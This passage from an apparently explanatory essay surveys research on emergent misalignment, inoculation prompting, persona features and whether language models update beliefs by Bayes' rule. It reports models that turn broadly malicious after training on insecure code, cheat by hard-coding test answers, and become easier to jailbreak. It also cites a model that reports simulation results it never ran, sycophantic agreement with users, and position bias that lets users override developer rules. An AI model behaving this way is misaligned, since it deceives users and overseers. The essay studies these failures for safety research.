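Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the insecure replies but changed the users' messages so that each asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned on the same test questions.

Likelihood ratios explain why the request should matter so much. Suppose that a malicious assistant plants a security hole in 80% of its programs, and an honest one leaves a hole by accident in 2%. An unrequested hole then has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of malice. If the user has asked for insecure code to show a class, both assistants supply it, say 95% of the time. The ratio is then 1, and the code is not evidence of malice because the request already explains it.

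In October 2025 two teams turned this idea into a training method called inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on flawed data add an instruction that asks for the flaw, then leave it out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added one line to the insecure-code data, describing the assistant as malicious and evil. This almost completely prevented the broad misalignment in GPT-4.1, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A prompt worded almost the same as an effective one, but that didn't mention the flaw, gave no protection.

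Another of their experiments shows that the prompt's effect depends on what the model has learned to expect. They first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with a prompt saying only that the assistant was Bob. This prompt kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish about as well as one stating explicitly that the assistant speaks Spanish. A parallel prompt about Alice, whom the model associated with capital letters, had a weaker effect.

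Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other kinds of flawed data. In one experiment, a model learned programming from solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for this cheating, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

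They also found a way to predict which prompts would work. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour, and this correlated with how well the prompt protected the model when used in training (0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases). This matters for the picture because a measurement made before training is a better guide to the likelihood ratio than an explanation made afterwards, when it is easy to invent a suitable character. For example, few people would have predicted that Tan and colleagues would get emergent misalignment from training on odd but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but they suggested that the model perceives malice in those tastes.

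The measurement fails in some cases. In one case, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they still protected it. Replacing one verb in a prompt also made that prompt much less effective, though its meaning barely changed.

### Evidence and the size of a training step

The likelihood ratios correctly predict the direction of these effects, but not their size. With prior odds of 1 to 999 and a ratio of 40, three insecure programs would make malice 98% probable, and the remaining 5,997 would make it virtually certain. But the fine-tuned model gave acceptable answers to most of the questions.

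Wang and colleagues found misalignment easy to reverse. They took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on about 120 secure ones. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. If training simply added up evidence, each secure program would have to count for as much as 50 insecure ones.

A little calculus shows how training can follow the direction of the evidence without following its amount. Suppose that a model mixes a malicious and an honest character, and that training can change only the log-odds of the malicious one. Each training step moves the log-odds in proportion to the slope of the log-probability of the reply. For a mixture, that slope has a simple form:

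change in log-odds = η × (posterior − prior)

Here η is the learning rate, and the prior and posterior are probabilities of the malicious character, not odds. With a prior of 0.1% and a likelihood ratio of 40, the posterior is 3.8%. If η is 0.1, the step adds about 0.004 to the log-odds, whereas Bayes' rule would add 3.7. Steps toward the malicious character also shrink as its probability approaches 1, because the posterior can then barely exceed the prior. The number of training examples is therefore a poor guide to how far a model has moved or how many examples would move it back.

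When the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior equals the prior and the step is zero. This connects the evidence explanation with the one Tan and colleagues prefer, in which the added prompt makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model. In the simple mixture both explanations make the same prediction, so the success of inoculation isn't evidence for one over the other.

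### Misbehaviour that hides in context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the model resulting from the request is often unsafe in some contexts. It should be safe in all of them if the request removed all the evidence of malice. The researchers tested fine-tuned models on the usual questions and then put the same questions in prompts that resembled the training data.

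| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

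The first three rows are compatible with a belief-updater. A character who is malicious only around code explains a mixture of bad code and good conversation better than one who is malicious everywhere. But the picture has to allow such conditional characters, and once it does, it no longer predicts that a bad habit will spread to everything. How far the habit spreads depends on what else is in the data.

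The last row is harder to explain. In that data the users had asked for the insecure code, so providing it shouldn't have been evidence of malice in conditional characters either. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so it may depend on how readily a given model treats the request as the reason for the insecure code.

Inoculated models have a similar weakness. After Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with a prompt describing a malicious assistant, it gave misaligned answers under system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that only asked for honesty. Tan and colleagues had seen something similar after telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code. Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated models against adopting Hitler's persona, but even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back. An instruction with the opposite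 meaning should be evidence against the persona, so the models had presumably learned to associate the persona with the form or wording of the prompt.

The models in the Hitler experiment were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Yet under one harmless prompt, some never called themselves Hitler and others did up to 90% of the time. A rule that maps evidence to beliefs can't produce that spread unless the models started with different priors or processed the evidence differently.

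The source of the training replies matters too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers, with a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, the same prompt later produced 21.6% misaligned replies to the usual questions. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, that prompt produced 11.6%, and related prompts produced none. Although 11.6% is still well above zero, the difference is roughly what the picture predicts, since a model has little to learn from answers it would already give to a prompt.

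### Looking for characters inside the network

So far the evidence comes from outputs. Researchers have also looked for characters in the network's activations.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features (out of 2.1 million) whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

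This intervention shows that the feature can cause the misbehaviour and that removing the feature reduces the misbehaviour. It is also good evidence that the route existed before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning reaches the feature by anything like Bayes' rule.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, but only training a model without such stories would show whether the stories are necessary.

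Marks and colleagues describe two related results in *The persona selection model*. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a direction to the activations produced the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in a prompt all moved the model along the same directions. This is the strongest internal evidence that training and prompting affect character in a similar way, but the two could still follow different rules for combining evidence.

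Lu and colleagues (2025) identified an "Assistant Axis" with the Assistant at one end, near helpful, professional human characters. Steering a model toward the other end seems to make it lose track of being an AI assistant. The axis also exists in the corresponding base models, so post-training appears to select a region of an existing space of characters, at least for this trait. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from the Assistant's end without steering.

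Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tried to separate bad character from bad information. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers to everyday questions that another model wrote under instructions to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. For comparison, they used answers that were simply incorrect. The evil answers caused much more misalignment and hardly changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test, while the incorrect ones lowered the scores and caused almost no misalignment. After the "evil" training, jailbreak prompts framed to suit that character succeeded on 76% of harmful requests to the Llama model and 81% to the Qwen model, up from 1% and 0%.

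These results fit the likelihood-ratio story, because openly malicious answers are stronger evidence of malice than mistakes are. But they are less surprising than the insecure-code result, since the models had trained on answers that expressed an intent to harm. Su and colleagues also found that activity along the "evil" direction rose with the behaviour. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational; their experiment changed the training data and the prompts, but not the direction itself.

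### How much do personas explain?

Studies of model internals may favour personas because of which features researchers can find. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues point out that features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates, which would lead researchers to find mostly reused ones. The toxic-persona study is open to this problem because Wang and colleagues built their dictionary of features from activations on pre-training text, so it may have missed anything that fine-tuning created from scratch. This undermines the claim that such features account for most of what training changes, but not the steering results, which showed that the feature controlled the behaviour.

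Researchers using other methods have found features specific to post-trained models. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of all features, but they often related to refusal and the chat format, both of which matter a great deal for safety.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because if it goes on long enough it can build skills that no text demonstrated. Programs that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess this way, with no human characters to draw on. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that training language models on reasoning problems likewise rewards routines such as generating several answers, comparing them and keeping the best. A persona can influence which answers are generated and which one is chosen, but the routine isn't a character trait. The essay also argues that a base model was trained on no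 text by real superintelligent AIs, so a model that became superintelligent through further training would have to extrapolate its character, perhaps badly. A reader replied that there would be no sudden break, and that motives reinforced throughout training would mostly persist.

Existing experiments only partly address this dispute. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers. A score carries far less information than a written reply, yet the model became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Reinforcement learning can therefore act through characters the model already has. But this was a short run on narrow tasks, so it is weak evidence about the effects of months of training on hard problems.

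Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their model is. They did not notice it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they expect that much larger runs could allow goals that belong to no persona. In their example of how deception could arise without a deceptive character, a language model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth, so an auditor who checked whether each character was honest would find nothing wrong.

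One of their own experiments shows traits of the Assistant appearing outside its role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a pleasant task and a harmful one, and had it continue the user's text. It predicted the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model mostly gave the two results about equal probability. A pure predictor of text would have no reason to favour either result. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, but allow that the network itself may have acquired preferences.

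### Defences that have earned credit

Inoculation prompting is the strongest candidate for a success of the picture. The controls show that the meaning of the added prompt matters, and a test before training can help engineers choose one. Anthropic has used the method in the reinforcement learning of production models, and Dubiński and colleagues report that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there. Engineers who use it should test the finished model with prompts that resemble the training data, including prompts that ask for the opposite of the flaw. They should also check whether the model has become easier to misuse, because inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave on request.

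The picture also supports checking what training data implies about the assistant's character, even when no single reply is dangerous. The model's activations can help. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic-persona feature become more active when 5% of the training data was bad code or bad health advice, though their behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level. The feature is therefore a useful early warning for a known problem, but they doubt that such a feature would be as easy to find if nobody knew what misbehaviour to look for.

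Adding good examples of AI behaviour to pre-training is a further defence. *The persona selection model* cites a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues increased the share of pre-training text describing well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Assistants trained from the resulting models behaved correspondingly better or worse. The researchers directly changed the supposed source of the assistants' character, which neither steering nor a search through web documents can do.

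## Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

The curves that researchers fitted to many-shot attacks could not show whether models follow Bayes' rule. A stricter test compares a model's answers with a standard that doesn't depend on the fit. One such standard is the correct forecast for a coin toss, which is determined by the prior and the record of earlier tosses. Another is logical consistency, since beliefs that obey the laws of probability can't contradict each other. Researchers have tested language models against both, and the results depend heavily on whether the model reasons before it answers.

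### Forecasts that should not drift

Take again the coin of unknown bias that landed heads 8 times in 10, for which the ideal forecast of heads is 75%. Another head would raise it to 10/13 and a tail would lower it to 9/13. Since the forecaster expects a head with probability 75%, the forecast it expects to hold after the next toss is

0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13 = 75%

A Bayesian forecaster's expected future forecast equals its present one, because if it could predict that its forecast would rise on average, it should raise the forecast now. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a martingale. It follows that the forecaster must now give the same forecast for the next toss as for a toss a hundred places later.

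Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property by showing a model 50 coin tosses and having it generate more, with each generated toss added to its input. They repeated this many times to see whether the average forecast moved. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, violations became more common. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly even on short runs. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The models they tested, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, are now old, but the test is still useful because it detects when a model's average forecast shifts in response to its own guesses, which contain no new information about the coin.

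Longer runs are harder to interpret. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model has a small chance p of departing from Bayes' rule at each step, its chance of doing so at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, that chance is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100, so a model that nearly always follows the rule would often fail a long test.

The test also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the tosses carries no information. A Bayesian who suspects that someone may swap the coin can give different forecasts for toss 51 and toss 150 without breaking any rule. A network trained on ordinary text, which usually changes as it goes on, might well predict change too. The violations are therefore stronger evidence against theories that assume exchangeable examples, including the theorem of Xie and colleagues, than against Bayesian accounts in general.

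Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A forecaster that says 50% after every toss passes perfectly but learns nothing. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme case when they applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly in one text. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. But on a set of common-sense questions, the answers it gave most often in these long runs were right only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once in the usual way. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt removed most of the early drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

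### Skewed priors and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the Bayesian view. They read the probability of heads directly from small open models. Before seeing any tosses, all the models gave heads a higher probability than tails. Base models put it at about 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias, while post-trained models adjusted somewhat to the stated bias. Showing the models sample tosses worked better than stating the bias. Three tosses improved the forecasts markedly, but even 100 did not fully correct them.

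Gupta and colleagues tested how the models weighed evidence by showing them 100 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They compared the models' forecasts with a modified Bayesian rule that keeps running counts of heads and tails, and multiplies both by a constant γ before adding each new toss. A γ of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, while a smaller γ gives older tosses less weight. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, depending on the model.

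The discount seems more than slight for some models, although Gupta and colleagues call it slight and attribute most of the errors to the priors. Under this rule, all past tosses together can never weigh more than 1/(1 − γ) new ones. That limit is about eight tosses for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (γ = 0.88) and about two for the post-trained version (γ = 0.47). A reasoner who suspected that the coin might change would also discount old tosses, so the discounting isn't necessarily irrational, but it is far from the simple sum of evidence in the help-desk example.

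The martingale test cannot detect this kind of forgetting, even though it makes the forecast depend heavily on which tosses came last. Suppose the running counts are 3 heads and 1 tail, for a forecast of 75%, and γ is 0.5, so the old counts are halved before each new toss is added. A head changes the counts to 2.5 and 0.5 and the forecast to 83.3%. A tail changes them to 1.5 and 1.5 and the forecast to 50%. The expected forecast is 0.75 × 83.3% + 0.25 × 50%, which is still 75%, so the forecaster passes the test.

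This kind of forgetting would help explain why one refusal at the end of a many-shot prompt seemed to have more effect than many refusals at the start. If models discount older refusals in the same way, an engineer should put counter-evidence last. But results from coin tosses are weak evidence for that advice, and the influence of some kinds of text may fade more slowly than that of others.

Gupta and colleagues also examined attention in Llama 3.1 8B. They divided the tosses into segments and found no correlation between the attention a segment received and the quality of the forecast (0.02 and −0.03 for the two coins). This weakens the argument that a long prompt dilutes an instruction by taking attention away from it. The amount of attention a token receives may be a poor measure of its influence, which also depends on what information the network draws from the token.

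Coin tosses leave out most of what makes real evidence difficult. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used evidence written as sentences instead. For each pair of rival hypotheses, they measured a base model's odds before and after a piece of evidence, and the probability the model assigned to that evidence under each hypothesis. If the model follows Bayes' rule, its log-odds should change by the logarithm of its own likelihood ratio.

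Across 6,460 comparisons per model, the correlation between the updates Bayes' rule required and the updates the model made ranged from about 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 14B. It rose closely with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). However, correlation ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always moved a tenth of the required distance would score a perfect 1. The slope of actual against required updates was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in the main comparison, so on average they moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods required. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 20 multiplies them by about 4. Part of this shortfall may come from errors in the measured likelihoods, which flatten the slope even if the model updates correctly.

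Larger models can also move too far. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven post-trained Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the results of up to 100 coin tosses during a conversation. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' forecasts often moved towards 0 or 100% when the tosses justified only a moderate lean. An engineer therefore can't correct for under-updating with a single factor, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the task.

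### Beliefs that lose money

A person who thinks an event has a 60% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses money for the person who accepts them, whatever happens. Someone can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities exactly when they break one of the basic laws of probability.

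Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) in forecasts of world events. In one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another, it gave an 88% chance that China would not. A model betting at those odds would pay $1.23 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1 whatever happens. Gemini also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it, although the second outcome can't happen without the first.

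The researchers tested Gemini, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three requirements: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When the questions came in separate chats, almost every combination of model and requirement had a violation rate above 50%. When they came in the same chat, Gemini broke a requirement in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30.

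The figure for separate chats somewhat overstates the inconsistency. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model with quite stable beliefs could fail by a percentage point. Some of their paired descriptions also differ in meaning. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and a share price can dip below $100 during the day without closing below it. But neither point explains a gap as large as the one between 35% and 88%.

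The figure for a single chat has the opposite weakness, because a model that can see it has just answered 35% can get 65% by subtraction. If the question about no blockade had come first, subtracting its answer of 88% would have given a blockade a 12% chance. Both pairs of answers are coherent, but they express different beliefs. A safety team that asks a model how dangerous a request is should therefore ask in several fresh chats, since answers within one chat may agree only because the model can see its first answer.

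### What reasoning and code change

A model with coherent beliefs can still update them badly, so Filbry and colleagues also compared models with an ideal Bayesian agent in two games. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify an animal. The game has no official likelihoods, so the researchers built the ideal posterior from the model's own judgements of how each question would be answered for each animal. In ProteinWorld, which they invented, the model ran up to six experiments to find out which of eight fictional proteins it had. The prompt contained the prior and all the probabilities, so there was one correct posterior and the model couldn't have memorised it.

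Without reasoning, all five open models tested ended both games giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points below the ideal agent's. The stronger models often picked the right protein but gave it the wrong probability. In a smaller example with four proteins, one measurement should have raised the probability of one protein to 96.7% and left the remaining 3.3% on another. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. Since the proteins had started out equally likely, its answer implied a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of about 29.

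With reasoning switched on, Gemma gave exactly 96.7%. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, the three models with a reasoning mode came very close to the correct posterior after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal agent. In its written working, Gemma extracted the numbers, computed each likelihood and applied Bayes' rule. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of room before finishing. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

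In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the likelihoods exactly, so a solver has to estimate them by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities in one four-protein example.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
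| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

Without access to code, Gemini identified the need for a simulation, described a suitable one, and reported results, although it had no way of running the simulation. Anyone who checked its reasoning would have found a sound method but invented numbers. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. This is a particularly bad error for a Bayesian, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 1.5 points of every correct value. When Gemma 4 31B had no access to code, it did not claim to have run anything.

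These results refute the blanket claim that language models can't update properly. According to Filbry and colleagues, *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, a related paper from the same year by Chacha Chen and colleagues, compares models' posteriors with the products of their own stated priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. The newer findings also show inconsistent updating. The same network can give a poor posterior when it must answer at once, an almost exact one when it can reason, and a fabricated one when the problem needs a tool it lacks.

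The success with reasoning supports the belief-updater picture but also raises a problem for it, because the picture was meant to describe what a network does automatically whenever it reads a context. A statistics student who can apply Bayes' rule on paper may still judge people badly on first impressions. Similarly, a model that writes out the rule and does the arithmetic has shown that it can apply the rule explicitly, but it may not update that way automatically.

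### From the hidden cause to the answer

In the rational-updater picture, a model infers a latent concept from the context and then uses it to produce its output. Samanta and colleagues tested these two steps separately. In one task, models saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. They replaced titles and genres with meaningless labels, so the models had to rely on the pattern of ratings.

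Larger models were better at identifying the type but often worse at predicting the rating. On a scale from 0 for perfect agreement with the Bayesian answer to 100 for none, Llama's error in identifying the type fell from 61 at 3 billion parameters to 45 at 70 billion, while its error in predicting the rating rose from 28 to 53. Some error was inevitable because the Bayesian reference had fuller information about each type than the models did, but that doesn't explain why the prediction error grew with model size while the identification error shrank.

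A medical task produced a similar split. A simulated patient described symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models assigned about 80% probability to the patient's true style, but their errors in judging the urgency of the case stayed roughly flat. When the researchers added the model's own guess about the style to the question, several of the medium and large models judged urgency better. These models had evidently inferred the patient's style but had not used it to judge urgency until the prompt stated it.

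Persona-based defences need a model to tell a malicious user from an honest one, and to reply to them differently. If an engineer tested only the first step and assumed the second, that assumption would often have been wrong in these tasks.

### When the user's opinion counts too much

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, often amounts in Bayesian terms to treating a bare opinion as strong evidence. Suppose a model gives a drug a 30% chance of working, and a user with no special knowledge says it works. If such users say so 60% of the time when a drug works and 50% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the probability should rise to 34%. A model that moves to 70% has treated the remark as having a likelihood ratio of 5.4.

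An opinion can justify a large change of mind, for example when it comes from the chemist who ran the trial. To separate reasonable deference from flattery, *BASIL* (2025) compares the probability a model states after new information with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates. This measures how far the model shifts beyond what Bayes' rule justifies, whereas a count of changed answers would mix the two.

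Samanta and colleagues measured a related bias using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Models either read the facts in stages or advised a simulated poster who told them the same facts in conversation. In conversation, models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. The larger models reduced this bias as damaging facts came out, while the smaller ones tended to keep it. A third-party judge found that 72% of the support the models offered went beyond what the facts so far could justify when the poster was defensive, compared with 60% when the poster was neutral and 56% when the poster accepted blame.

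The errors resemble those of a shifted prior. Conversation made the final verdicts worse when the poster was at fault and better when the poster was not, so for most models the average error hardly changed. A test that reported only average accuracy would have missed the bias. A model's own replies could also influence its later judgments. Llama 3B told one apologetic poster, who was in the wrong, that they had done nothing wrong, and that reassurance became part of the context for its later responses. The martingale test checks for this fault, in which a model's own words move its beliefs.

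The experiment involved whole conversations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single stated opinion. But it shows that models can respond differently to the same facts depending on whether they are talking to the person who benefits from the answer.

### Training on Bayesian guesses

If models don't update well by default, developers can train them to. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, is told which one the user wanted, and tries again, for five rounds. Untrained models often stopped improving after the first round. The researchers, who also included Linlu Qiu, fine-tuned some models on the correct choices and others on the guesses of a Bayesian program. The program's guesses were often wrong in the early rounds, when it had little information about the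 user, yet they made better training data than the correct choices. Models trained on the guesses agreed with the program about 80% of the time and also did better at recommending hotels and products, for which they had no training.

A model could learn to imitate such guesses without holding anything like the program's beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for those beliefs inside the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the activations in both models' middle layers. These estimates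 resembled the program's, and the resemblance was closer in the Bayesian version.

They then changed the activations to insert a different belief, for example that the user strongly preferred cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the program's would have. The Bayesian version responded correctly 77% of the time. The version trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, close to chance, although the researchers could read a belief from its activations too. In the upper layers of the Bayesian version, they could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

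Tsvilodub and colleagues also had an ordinary program choose the best flight using the beliefs they had read from each network. This improved agreement with the ideal choice by only 2 percentage points for the Bayesian version but by 9 points for the other version, so the second network contained information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

### Working out a belief and acting on it

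The distinction in the flight experiment matters for safety because a model may be able to compute a posterior when asked, and may even represent one without being asked, while its decision to comply with a request depends on something else. The experiments in this section tested forecasts, games, recommendations and advice, but none measured refusals. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence about what a model does when a user asks for something dangerous.

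Even with a perfect posterior, the model must also weigh the consequences of that decision. Suppose that helping a malicious user does 50 times as much harm as helping an honest one does good. The model should then refuse when the probability of malice exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If one user in a thousand is malicious and the wording of a request has a likelihood ratio of 29, the probability is 2.8% and the model should refuse. If the model treats that ratio as 1.8, as Gemma did in the protein example when it answered without reasoning, its estimate falls below 0.2%, which favors complying. Another model could get the probability right and still comply because it gives too little weight to the harm. These failures need different fixes, but an engineer can't tell them apart from the compliance alone.

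Asking the model what it believed is an imperfect remedy. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models' stated beliefs fit their decisions, which it distinguishes from whether those beliefs are coherent. A decision maker can truthfully report beliefs that break the laws of probability, and a model could state coherent probabilities that don't affect what it does. Samanta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pal and colleagues that found a gap between models' coherent updates and the actions they then took.

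The way an engineer asks also matters. A model asked about the user's intentions with reasoning switched on may give an excellent estimate. But if the deployed model replies without reasoning, or reasons only about how to carry out the task, it never runs the process that produced that estimate. The test should use the product's reasoning settings and record what the model does as well as what it says. To find out whether a belief about the user controls the decision to refuse, researchers would have to change that belief inside the network, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did for flights, and see whether the model still complies.

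## What changes a model's answer when the evidence stays the same?

If a language model treats its context as evidence, it should change its answer only when the context gives it a reason to. Reordering the same documents or adding irrelevant pages shouldn't change the answer. Researchers have tested models for the effects of order, position and length, mostly with factual questions. Older and smaller models often fail these tests, while some of the newest come close to passing. This matters for safety because anyone who supplies part of a prompt can choose where to put things in it and how long to make it.

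### When order is evidence

A user who writes "book the flight for Tuesday" and later "make it Thursday" wants to fly on Thursday, and a belief-updater can infer this because its evidence includes the order of the messages. Bayes' rule requires the same answer for every order only when the order carries no information, as when a program pastes documents into a prompt in random order or an examiner shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question. A model whose answer changes with the order in such cases has a position bias.

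A text's position can also show who wrote it. In most assistants, the developer's rules come first and the user's messages follow. A user's later message should replace the same user's earlier one, but not the developer's rules merely because it comes after them. A general preference for the latest text therefore helps a model follow a user's changed instructions, but it is also a security flaw because it can let users override the developer's rules.

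Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, found that a network can depend on the same machinery to process order that matters and order that doesn't. They took Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. These numbers normally count through the whole prompt, but in the altered version they restarted with every example, so they no longer showed which example came first. In one task, the model had to predict the next symbol from an unordered set of examples. The change cut the variance of its predictions across different orders about 21-fold, while its average loss rose only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In another task, the first example had a special role, so order mattered, and the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. An engineer who removed a model's position information would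 remove much of the bias, but also much of the model's ability to use order when it matters.

### How much evidence is a change of order worth?

Suppose that a model complies with 2% of a set of harmful requests. Someone then shuffles the background documents in the prompt, whose order means nothing, and the model complies with 20%. The odds of compliance have gone from 2/98 to 20/80, and the ratio between them is

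(20/80) / (2/98) = 12.25

Under Bayes' rule, moving a belief from 2% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12.25. The shuffle has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the belief should stay at 2%. The shift is 2.5 in log-odds, about the same as the effect of three or four compliant examples with a likelihood ratio of 2 each. In the earlier calculation where a persona took over after 16 examples, a shift of this size would lower the crossover to between five and six examples.

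The ratio also distinguishes changes that are equal in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 68% is 18 points, like the rise from 2% to 20%, but its ratio is only 2.1. Dangerous compliance is usually rare, so a change that is small in points can be large on the scale that the belief-updater picture uses.

The ratio measures the size of an effect but doesn't show that a belief has changed. A shuffle might change how the model gets from its estimate of the user's intentions to a reply, without changing the estimate itself.

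### Bayesian on average

Chlon and colleagues offer the most careful defence of the Bayesian view against tests like the martingale test. They accept that models give different forecasts for different orders of exchangeable data, and that a model which does so isn't computing an exact posterior. They then ask how much this worsens its forecasts, as measured by log loss. On average, a forecaster's log loss exceeds the ideal by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the ideal forecast and its own.

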